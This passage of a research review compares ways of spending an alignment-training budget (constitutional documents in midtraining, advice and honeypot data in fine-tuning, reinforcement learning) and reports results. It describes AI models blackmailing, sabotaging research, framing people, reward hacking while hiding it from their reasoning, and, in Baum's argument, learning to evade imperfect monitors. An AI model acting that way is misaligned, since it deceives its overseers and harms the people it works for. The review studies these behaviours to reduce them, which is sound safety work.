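The experiment also had no arm that received the same content in fine-tuning. It shows that constitutional documents work better than the same procedure without them, but not that midtraining is the best stage for this content. Adding conversations about the same values to fine-tuning might have reduced blackmail just as much. The fine-tuning was also orders of magnitude smaller than the largest open post-training runs and included no preference training, so the results don't show whether the benefit would survive a full pipeline.

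In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two stages, but only for compliance with harmful requests. They started from about 185,000 prompts, 23% of them unsafe. For each prompt, the base model wrote a reasoning trace with an answer, and a structured document covering the task, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. A larger model filtered the results. The final dataset had about 198 million tokens, split roughly equally between documents and chat transcripts with reasoning.

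| Model | Attack success rate, base model | After midtraining | Base model after fine-tuning | Midtrained model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% | 8.4% | 17.2% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% | 6.6% | 10.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 3.4% |

Fine-tuning here used 10,000 examples, half of them about safety. When the examples included no safety data, the midtrained Qwen3-4B still complied with only 7.6% of harmful requests, versus 13.6% for the model without midtraining. After reinforcement learning on only general tasks, the midtrained model scored 1.4 points lower on safety than it did when training included safety tasks, while the other model scored 13.2 points lower.

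To compare the stages, Zhao and colleagues used only the reasoning transcripts, about 105 million tokens, to either fine-tune or midtrain Qwen3-4B. The attack success rate was 22.8% with fine-tuning and 7.5% with midtraining. This would be strong evidence for midtraining if only the stage had changed, but the training methods also differed. Midtraining taught the model to predict every token, including the user's prompt, and packed several examples into each sequence, whereas fine-tuning normally trained only on the assistant's tokens, one example at a time.

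The fine-tuning result is also strangely poor. In the main comparison, fine-tuning the same base model on about 10,000 of its own reasoning traces brought the rate down to 10.8%, so using about 180,000 traces seems to have made the result worse. Some of midtraining's 15-point advantage may come from how the researchers set up the fine-tuning run. A better comparison would tune each method separately and repeat both at several model sizes.

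Adding the documents to the transcripts almost doubled the number of tokens but changed the attack success rate after fine-tuning by less than one percentage point at every model size. The ratio of safe to unsafe prompts mattered much more. With the total held fixed, a model trained only on safe prompts remained easy to attack, while one trained only on unsafe prompts never complied with an attack but often refused harmless requests. A mixture with one quarter unsafe prompts gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests.

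Other methods used more data and did worse on these tests. Zhao and colleagues trained the same models on 2.7 billion tokens from Maini and colleagues and on 1.3 billion from Tice and colleagues. After fine-tuning on the balanced mixture, Qwen3-4B complied with 7.7% of harmful requests with the Maini data and 7.3% with the Tice data, compared with 5.5% with Zhao and colleagues' own method. Tice and colleagues designed their data to prevent deception and power-seeking, not to produce refusals, so these results are little evidence of how well it serves its original purpose.

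### What happens as the amount grows

Baines and colleagues varied the amount of alignment data directly, in an invented setting where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The clerk follows either a charter with fairness rules or a policy of choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models on documents about one approach, then on 8,192 demonstrations in which both approaches led to the same choice. They tested the models on cases where the two approaches called for different choices.

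The table shows how often models trained on charter documents followed the charter. The figures in brackets are for control models trained on ordinary text.

| Tokens of charter documents | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18% (21%) | not tested | not tested |
| 5 million | 39% (29%) | 48% (40%) | not tested |
| 19 million | 49% (18%) | 46% (32%) | not tested |
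| 50 million | 65% (22%) | 62% (26%) | not tested |
| 190 million | not tested | 75% (43%) | 90% (37%) |
| 1 billion | not tested | not tested | 89% (no control) |

These results form a rough dose-response curve. On the 12-billion-parameter model, each doubling between 1 million and 50 million tokens added about 8 percentage points on average. On GLM-4.5-Air, the largest of the three models, going from 190 million to 1 billion tokens added nothing. An earlier run of that model, with a somewhat different recipe, had already reached 84% with 20 million tokens. The documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any of the three amounts tried.

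The controls show how noisy these results are. None of them was trained on charter documents, but their rates ranged from 26% to 43% on the 27-billion-parameter model. Most cells in the table come from a single training run, so a difference between two neighbouring rows could easily be chance. The token counts also include repetition. The largest dataset held 250 million tokens, so the 1-billion-token model was apparently trained on it four times. A billion tokens of new documents might have had a larger effect.

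Changing the content could matter as much as a tenfold change in amount. Half of the charter documents normally contained a worked example of a clerk applying the rules. When Baines and colleagues replaced these documents with general descriptions, the 12-billion-parameter model followed the charter in 37% of cases after 50 million tokens, compared with 39% after 5 million tokens of the usual mix. Larger amounts also gave little protection when later fine-tuning included a few examples that contradicted the charter.

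More data can also make the result worse. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) found this with a more specialised technique. The midtraining documents describe AIs that misbehave in a context marked by a newly invented token and behave well everywhere else. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with this token in the prompt, and tested it without the token. They wanted the model to associate the bad behaviour with that context instead of adopting it generally.

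They trained nine versions of Nemotron 3 Super on between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of these documents. Ten million tokens had little effect. The average misalignment rate on tests unlike the fine-tuning data was lowest at 300 million tokens, at 19%, and rose to 26% at 1.8 billion. The rate on requests for the same kind of advice as in fine-tuning rose from 26% to 38%. A comparable model without midtraining had rates of 41% and 49%, respectively.

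The increase seems too large to be only noise, though there was just one midtraining run for each amount. An earlier model trained on a different sample of 300 million tokens had rates of 17% and 21%, so two runs with the same amount of data differed by 2 and 5 points. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models struggle to learn conditional statements from documents. With enough repetition, the descriptions of misbehaviour could outweigh the statement that it belongs only in one context. If that is the cause, documents that mostly describe good behaviour may not have the same problem.

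The best amount did not reliably carry over to other models. The settings that worked at 120 billion parameters had no consistent effect at 30 billion and a mixed effect at 550 billion. A simpler method without any midtraining also worked about as well on the broader tests and better on the narrow one. In this method, the fine-tuning prompts included an ordinary instruction to give harmful advice, which was removed for testing.

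Some evidence suggests that the documents used by Tice and colleagues take effect quickly. They tested their models about every 8.4 billion tokens during midtraining and found misalignment close to its final rate early in the stage. Alignment documents made up 1% of the mixture, so the first test came after about 84 million of their 500 million tokens. However, these were base models, and their results changed a good deal after post-training. Tice and colleagues also suggest that fiction about good AIs may teach less per token than their scenario-based documents, because much of it is about plot, scenery and other characters.

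These results don't establish a reliable scaling law for alignment midtraining. The two available curves cover an invented assignment task and a technique for containing bad behaviour. One levels off and the other turns back up. Nobody has published a similar curve showing how documents about a real constitution affect agents after full post-training.

### The amounts as a share of pretraining

The next table compares the main experiments by tokens, compute and share of the base model's training text. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 18 trillion pretraining tokens. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives more than 30 trillion for the first stage, about 5 trillion for the second and hundreds of billions for the third, so the table uses 35 trillion. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives 25 trillion. The compute column uses the standard formula with active parameters, and all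 columns exclude replay data.

| Experiment | Base model | Tokens of alignment data | FLOP | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 million | 8 × 10^18 | 0.0002% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 41 million | 8 × 10^18 | 0.0001% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 198 million | 5 × 10^18 | 0.0006% |
| Cho and colleagues, without reasoning | Nemotron 3 Super | 137 million | 1 × 10^19 | 0.0005% |
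| Cho and colleagues, with reasoning | Nemotron 3 Super | 258 million | 2 × 10^19 | 0.001% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, best amount | Nemotron 3 Super | 300 million | 2 × 10^19 | 0.001% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, largest amount | Nemotron 3 Super | 1.8 billion | 1.3 × 10^20 | 0.007% |
| Tice and colleagues, midtraining only | 6.9-billion-parameter model | 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | 0.09% |

The figure for Li and colleagues is probably too high. They released their midtrained model as an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained while the original ones stay fixed. Training an adapter takes about 4 operations per original parameter per token instead of 6, which would reduce the total to about 5 × 10^18 FLOP. Adding an equal amount of replay data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, would double the compute in any row.

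Alignment data's share of pretraining is a poor guide to how much to add. Tice and colleagues used about as much compute on alignment documents as the best run by O'Brien and colleagues, but Tice and colleagues' share was about 75 times larger because their base model had trained on far less text. Applying their share, 0.09%, to Nemotron 3 Super would require about 23 billion tokens of alignment documents. That is more than ten times the largest amount in the table, and results had already started getting worse in that experiment.

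A fixed number of tokens may not suit every model size either. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a way to measure how the need for alignment training changes with scale:

B(N) = a × N^α

B is the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target, N is a measure of capability such as model size, and a and α are constants fitted to the data. If α is below 1, B grows more slowly than N. In data on training small classifiers to withstand attacks, Canale found an exponent of 0.60 for the compute needed to bring attack success below 10%. A model ten times larger would then need about four times the compute. In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponents were −0.05 for truthfulness and 0.48 for the dispositions that models reported. The results for sycophancy and for removing a hidden backdoor were inconclusive.

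These exponents suggest that the required effort depends on the behaviour, and that a constant percentage of compute could be too much for some behaviours. They do not measure midtraining tokens, so we cannot use them to estimate how many tokens a larger model would need from the 41 million used for a 32-billion-parameter model.

A developer therefore has to find the amount by experiment. Trying 40, 120 and 360 million tokens would cover most of the range in which researchers have reported large gains. With equal replay data, all three runs on a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 170 H100-hours and cost less than $500. If each smaller dataset is a subset of the next larger one, as in Baines and colleagues' experiments, the developer only has to write the largest, and differences in content are less likely to obscure the effect of amount. Writing 360 million tokens with GPT-6.1 Sol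 would cost $3,600. Post-training and testing each version, with enough repeated runs to tell a real difference from noise, would probably take most of the budget.

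## Spending on alignment in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After midtraining, a small amount of data can still change a model's behaviour a great deal, and how well the data is written can matter more than how much of it there is. In experiments at Anthropic, 3 million tokens of one kind of conversation reduced misaligned behaviour about as much as 85 million tokens of another.

### What each dataset achieved per token

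Kutasov and colleagues ran these experiments to find out why Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests and how to stop it. They averaged results from three honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 took the misaligned action in 22% of cases.

They first trained the model on scenarios much like the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. A judge model then kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning on them only cut the misalignment rate to 15%, even though the scenarios were so similar to the tests.

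The next version kept the same kind of scenario but improved the reasoning in the answers. While generating them, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation. The best instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, avoid deception and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training, so the model learned from the answers alone. This lowered the misalignment rate to about 3%.

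Two of the transcripts illustrate the difference. In one from the original set, an AI that inspects damaged boats could sabotage a rival system. It refuses, but most of its reasoning is about vessel safety and its other goals. In a transcript written with the extra instruction, an AI could falsify performance data to protect itself from an unfair comparison. It reasons about its duty to be honest, then decides to finish its assigned work and object to the comparison openly, through the proper channels.

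In the third kind of data, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval, because attacks are moving faster than the analysts. Claude declines to choose a threshold. It asks why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests immediate automatic action only for measures that are easy to reverse. Training on just 3 million tokens of such advice lowered the misalignment rate to about 1%, although the AI in these conversations never used a tool or faced a temptation of its own.

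| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate | Percentage points removed per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% | – |
| Honeypots, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% | 0.2 |
| Honeypots, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% | 0.6 |
| Same, larger dataset | 85 million | 1% | 0.2 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | 1% | 7 |

The difference between the first two honeypot datasets is not due to their size, since Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each. Adding more of the better transcripts helped, but with sharply diminishing returns. The last 55 million tokens reduced misalignment by only 2 percentage points. That was still two-thirds of the remaining misalignment, which could matter for a model that handles millions of tasks a day.

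The honeypot rates are too low to separate the best datasets, so a broader test is more informative. On an automated audit that covered many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did better than the models trained on either amount of honeypot data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had also trained on the honeypot scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in other ways too, so the audit of the experimental models is better evidence.

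A developer that trains a model on scenarios close to a test also can no longer use that test to learn how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations. The developer would have to build another test, and a compute budget does not account for this.

### The effect of rewriting the answers

The pipeline for the advice data had six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can cover.
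2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt.
5. Generate an answer with an extra instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer.

Kutasov and colleagues left out individual steps to see which ones mattered. Without the improved prompts, the misalignment rate was 2%, which was within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite, which left the same scenarios with ordinary answers, the rate was 19%, barely below the original model's 22%.

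This complicates the comparison with honeypots, because the honeypot answers apparently were not rewritten in a similar way. With only the extra instruction, the honeypot dataset reached 3% and the advice dataset, a tenth the size, reached 19%. Rewriting the honeypot answers might have made them much more efficient too. The experiment shows that a small, well-written dataset can work, but how much of the reduction in data came from using advice remains unclear.

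Careful rewriting is affordable when the dataset is small. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but suppose one has 100 billion active parameters. At the hardware efficiency and October rental price used earlier, training it on the 3 million tokens of advice data would cost about $4, and training it on 85 million tokens about $120. At $20 per million output tokens, generating the advice data would cost $240 if the pipeline wrote four tokens for every one it kept. Writing 85 million tokens once would cost $1,700.

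Finding a good recipe probably takes more compute than using it. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and describe this iteration as one of the most important parts of the work. They mostly used supervised fine-tuning because it was faster, and report that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning made 16 attempts at each prompt, each as long as a fine-tuning transcript, it would take about 27 times as much compute as one pass of fine-tuning. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to compare datasets and keep reinforcement learning for the best ones.

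### Teaching the constitution through documents or chat

Cho and colleagues left open whether constitutional documents work better than fine-tuning on the same content. To test a version of this question, Kutasov and colleagues converted each of several sets of documents about Claude's constitution into conversations, in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with information from the documents. They then trained separate models on the documents and on the conversations.

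The documents were better at teaching facts about the constitution and led to fewer invented details. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas a chat transcript full of unfamiliar claims may teach the model that the assistant makes things up. The comparison measured knowledge and stated values, so it does not show that documents are better at preventing blackmail.

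In separate experiments, training on documents did reduce blackmail. The researchers trained base models on the documents, then on a small amount of general chat data so that the models could hold a conversation. More than 300 million tokens of varied documents, including some fiction, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A mixture with more positive stories about AI cut it from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount reported, though the smaller datasets also had a slightly different mix of documents.

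Training on about 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow the constitution reduced misalignment substantially, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Adding another 12,000 or so stories (30 million tokens), in which characters set healthy boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, to the other documents reduced misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. The researchers do not know whether the psychological themes were necessary or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

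These documents had far less effect per token than the advice data, but the two results are not directly comparable. The document experiments started from base models and measured rates of blackmail (the 65% and 19%), while the advice experiment fine-tuned a finished model and averaged the results of three tests. The two kinds of data also serve different purposes. Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. Documents and stories about AIs in general could improve how the model behaves when it departs from that character.

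Even after document training, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Adding high-quality fine-tuning data did not remove this difference, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed it.

### Whether the gains lasted through reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether reinforcement learning would erase the benefit of the documents. They prepared four versions of a model in Anthropic's smaller Haiku class. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three trained first on constitutional documents, then one on the same general data, one on conversations about harmful requests, and one on conversations about the model's own values. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning.

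The versions trained on documents kept their advantage on the honeypots, the questions about the constitution and the automated audit. Reinforcement learning reduced misalignment further, so the benefits of the two methods added up. However, the researchers deliberately used environments aimed at harmlessness, which were the most likely to improve the model's behaviour. The experiment does not show that the gains would survive a long run of coding or computer-use tasks.

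The same limitation affects their explanation of why Claude 4 blackmailed people. They concluded that its safety training had gaps, not that capability training had encouraged the blackmail. One of their reasons was that alignment improved during reinforcement learning even in the version without documents. If that run used only harmlessness environments, it provides little evidence about the effect of capability training.

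Most of these experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are older or smaller than Anthropic's current best models. Anthropic has applied the methods to every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. A model that never misbehaves on their honeypots could also still fail in other ways. In summer 2026, Anthropic described new scenarios in which frontier models covertly sabotaged AI research they objected to. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline.

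### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and preference pairs

Kutasov and colleagues compared demonstrations with one another, but a developer also has to decide how many demonstrations and preference pairs to collect. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) studied this choice in more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The four tasks were summarising posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. The budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples, and preference pairs made up the rest.

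With fewer than 1,000 examples, training only on demonstrations worked best. With more examples, a mixture of demonstrations and preference pairs did better, often with about three pairs for every demonstration. The split could matter more than the number of examples. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations.

Leaving out demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model tended to answer with a word or a short phrase, while the training data required numbered steps. DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, which made it hard to learn the new format from preference pairs alone. After training on 10,000 pairs, the model wrote long, rambling answers, and in one problem it kept repeating the same line. Replacing 1,000 of the pairs with demonstrations fixed the format.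 Raghavendra and colleagues report that spending under 10% of the budget on demonstrations improved results on such tasks by 15 to 20%.

The best split also depends on prices. When GPT-4o wrote and judged the mathematics data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a preference judgement $0.0011. These prices favour preference pairs even more than the experiments with equal prices did. Demonstrations remained the better choice for small budgets, or when writing an answer was much cheaper than comparing two.

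Compute was a small part of the cost for models of this size. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a rented processor and cost about $1.75, or roughly $0.0002 per example. (The paper gives $0.00001, which appears to be an arithmetic error.) For a model with 100 billion parameters, the same method would cost around $0.002 per example, about as much as having GPT-4o write a demonstration. A developer of a large model would therefore need to account for the cost of compute when choosing the split.

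These results are only indirect evidence about alignment. Raghavendra and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same task, while alignment training is supposed to change behavior in situations that the training examples don't cover. None of their tests measured deception, sabotage or blackmail. They also measured the budget by the number of examples, but Kutasov and colleagues found that rewriting the answers could lower the misalignment rate from 19% to 1% with essentially the same number of examples.

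Preference pairs also need a reliable judge. Mathematics answers are fairly easy to check for correctness and format, but in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the preference model chose worse examples of ethical dilemmas than a judge model that only checked whether the assistant had behaved well. A developer that followed the three-to-one ratio with a judge like that preference model could spend most of its budget training the wrong behavior. The finding most likely to carry over to alignment is that a model needs some demonstrations before preference training, particularly if the desired answers look very different from what it already writes.

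The published safety data that Tice and colleagues used has a very different split, with almost six demonstrations for every preference pair. Nobody has tested whether reversing that ratio would make their models less misaligned.

### Alignment environments alongside capability training

As laboratories do more reinforcement learning on coding, research and computer use, the alignment environments that worked for a chatbot may no longer be enough. Kutasov and colleagues tested one way to adapt them with little extra work. Besides adding the unused tool descriptions to their chat-style environments, they wrote longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described a situation where helping with the harmful request might seem acceptable. They did not change the users' messages.

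The researchers trained the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4 on different mixtures of the old and new environments. When the mixture included some of the new ones, the model's behaviour on the honeypots improved faster, by a small but statistically significant amount. The developer would need fewer training steps to reach the same result, although each step takes somewhat more compute because the prompts are longer. The developer did not have to write any new harmful requests, so the improvement took little extra work.

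How much alignment training should grow depends on what the added capability training does to the model. Suppose a developer has 5,000 alignment tasks among 100,000 training tasks, then adds 900,000 coding tasks. The alignment share falls from 5% to 0.5%, but the model still trains on the same 5,000 alignment tasks. Those may be enough if the coding tasks don't affect the model's values. If the coding tasks introduce new situations, such as long projects with access to company systems, the developer needs alignment tasks that cover them. If some coding tasks reward bad behaviour, the developer may need either better coding tasks or more alignment training for each flawed one it adds.

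Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a theoretical argument for worrying about that last case. He considers an agent that earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule pays on average if

gain in expected task reward > probability of detection × penalty

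For example, suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time when it obeys the rules and 70% when it breaks them. If a success is worth 1 point and the penalty is also 1 point, breaking the rules earns more reward on average whenever the monitor catches fewer than 30% of violations. A monitor that catches 35% is enough at first. But if the agent learns to hide violations and the detection rate falls to 25%, more training will make it break the rules more often. Doubling the penalty would lower the threshold to 15%, which helps only until the agent hides violations well enough to bring detection below that.

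Separate alignment training may not solve this. Baum argues that an agent that can tell alignment training from task training can learn to follow safety rules in the first but not the second. He compares this to a model that explains a rule well when asked but ignores it while preparing an unauthorised cyberattack, as he says happened in the Hugging Face incident. If he is right, doubling the chat-based alignment environments could improve the model's answers in chat without changing what it does as an agent. The developer would have to reward safe behaviour within the coding and computer-use tasks.

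The argument does not show how often real models make this distinction. The experiment with unused tools is consistent with the argument, since alignment training worked better when it looked more like agent work. But the added variety could explain that result just as well.

A developer could make a better decision if it knew which tasks were making the model worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure this by quantifying how different training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. If such measurements prove reliable for large models, a developer that finds a few tasks causing most of an unwanted trait could repair or remove them, which might take much less compute than adding alignment training across the whole run.

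Published evidence does not yet support any ratio of alignment to capability environments. No 2026 study seems to have held the capability tasks fixed while varying the amount of alignment training. A useful test would give alignment tasks 1%, 3% and 10% of the GPU-hours, testing each share both in plain chat and in settings that resemble the capability tasks. If the setting mattered more than the percentage, developers would do better to redesign their alignment environments than to add more.

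### A penalty that made misbehaviour harder to see

More training against a problem can also make it harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

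Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of its solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that its reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who looked only at the reasoning would have been misled into thinking that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 at the end. Hacks that the model did not mention would rise from 11 to 46, while those it disclosed would fall only from 89 to 80.

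Google compared this with a similar run in which it hid the reasoning from the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacks less often. The evidence that the penalty increased hacking is weaker, because models can learn more shortcuts during reinforcement learning without it. The run was small and not part of any released model.

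Spending more compute on the same penalty could have removed more signs of the shortcuts from the model's reasoning without stopping the model from taking them. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise a model's written reasoning. Developers who want to keep monitoring that reasoning could instead combine alignment documents with demonstrations that contain no reasoning, as Li and colleagues did.

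Better data in other stages would not necessarily have prevented the shortcuts either. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their documents and advice to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. There, a developer may get more from its alignment budget by fixing the tasks and checking solutions directly. If a task no longer rewards a shortcut, training is less likely to teach the model to take or hide it.

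## Testing whether early alignment training survives later training

Models are trained on alignment documents before most of the training that teaches them to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Two 2026 studies tested whether the documents' effect lasts through that later training, and both found conditions in which it largely disappears.

### Reasoning training without safety training

OpenAI started from a base model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model it released in 2025. It trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, without replay data. It trained a second copy on the same amount of text about misbehaving AIs, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have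 strengthened or interfered with the effect of the documents. The finished models scored similarly on science and programming benchmarks.

The three groups of tests were progressively less similar to the documents. On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the models trained on aligned documents did best and those trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps between models were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions from an AI safety textbook.

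The models then took seven chat tests. One used real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to elicit deception, and another gave the model a reason to blackmail someone. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of the seven. The model with aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, but the model with misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the third model on every test. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model, however the AIs in the text behave. The third model had also trained on 340 million fewer tokens, so the extra training could explain some of the difference.

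The last group of tests evaluated the models as agents. Some tasks gave an agent the chance to secretly break rules, and others were coding problems with impossible requirements, which a model could pass only by cheating. The model trained on aligned documents had the best score on two of these tests and the worst on another. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

OpenAI describes these as early negative results and lists several reasons for caution. It tested only fictional scenarios, and documents about a model's own rules might work better. It might also have used too few documents, or their effect might have lasted longer if it had added them earlier in training. The documents could also have made the models better at recognising tests, which would make even the gains on the multiple-choice questions hard to trust.

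### How 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens

Baines and colleagues tested what happens when later training contradicts the documents. They used the dispatch task from their experiments on the amount of data. In this task, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs by charter or by price. Under the charter, which doesn't mention price, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has done fewer than three runs that week and has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, and three further rules break ties.

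In one fine-tuning example, a run has difficulty 4 and five crews have applied. Only a crew called Kest has enough skill, and its quote comes to 405 coins, against 510 for the next cheapest. Kest is the correct answer whether the clerk follows the charter or picks the cheapest crew, so the example doesn't show which rule the clerk should use. In the tests, the crew required by the charter cost on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew.

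The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has 110 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. It was trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents, made up of about 47.5 million unique tokens repeated four times. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned this model and its control on several versions of the 8,192 assignment examples. The table shows how often each model followed the charter when the charter conflicted with price.

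| Assignment examples used in fine-tuning | With charter documents | Control |
|---|---|---|
| All consistent with both policies | 90% | 37% |
| 2% favour the charter | 92% | 77% |
| 2% favour the cheapest crew | 13% | 5% |
| All favour the charter | 98% | 98% |

Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, cut charter-following from 90% to 13%. The charter documents' advantage over the control shrank from 53 percentage points to 8. A model trained on a billion tokens of these documents did little better, at 17%.

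When the same number of examples, 164, favoured the charter instead, the control's rate rose from 37% to 77%, although it had not been trained on any charter documents. If a developer can demonstrate a behaviour, a few good examples may therefore have almost as much effect as a large midtraining run.

The effect of the documents about choosing the cheapest crew was somewhat more resistant to later training. After training in which 2% of examples favoured the charter, the model chose the cheapest crew in 46% of cases, down from 92%. Baines and colleagues call this a reversal too, but the model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's crew, which it chose in 38% of cases.

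The paper gives three totals for the conflicting text: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. Each of the 164 examples has between 300 and 1,200 tokens, so the total should be between 49,000 and 197,000. The lowest figure is therefore slightly too small, and the highest may count both passes over the data. The number of examples is more reliable than these totals. The model learned to produce only a small part of this text, because fine-tuning measured errors only on the clerk's answers, which made up about 2% of each example, or between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens in total.

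Chat tests did not reveal the change. The model that followed the charter in 90% of cases and the one that followed it in 13% knew its rules about equally well and were about equally likely to say that they preferred following rules to maximising profit. Reminding a 27-billion-parameter version to follow the charter did not noticeably help unless the prompt also listed the rules.

The effect was less extreme in a more realistic test. Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' experiment, in which documents about a specification made Qwen2.5-32B less likely to misbehave when given access to company email. They then replaced some of the demonstrations with answers that violated the specification.

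| Demonstrations that contradict the specification | Misalignment rate with documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |
| 20% | 67% | not given |

When 2% of the demonstrations were bad, the documents still lowered the misalignment rate by 34 percentage points, but the rate rose fivefold anyway. At 20%, the model was as misaligned as before any alignment training. Qwen3-32B was less sensitive and reached that point only at 80%.

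Li and colleagues reported a much flatter curve for Qwen2.5-32B. But that curve started at about 50% with no contradictory demonstrations, which left the model little room to get worse. Their main experiment gave 5% for apparently the same training.

### Rules that nobody demonstrated

A developer can fix contradictory examples if it finds them. But alignment documents are appealing largely because they might teach behaviour nobody can demonstrate. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that all followed the charter but never depended on two of its seven rules for choosing a crew. The documents had covered both rules.

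With the documents, GLM-4.5-Air applied the two missing rules in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for the control. Gemma 3 27B improved from 26% to 37%. Both models applied the demonstrated rules almost perfectly with or without the documents. The gains on the missing rules shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced documents containing worked examples of those two rules with the same amount of general description. Some of the apparent learning from principles may therefore have been learning from those examples.

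A second setting gave a more surprising result. The documents described "Python 4", an invented programming language with odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons and writing AND in capitals. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of the rules and left out four others. The table shows how often the models used each group of rules before and after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples.

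| Model | Tokens of documents | Demonstrated rules | Rules left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 22 million | 16% → 83% | 48% → 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56 million | 39% → 88% | 60% → 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 200 million | 76% → 91% | 75% → 50% |

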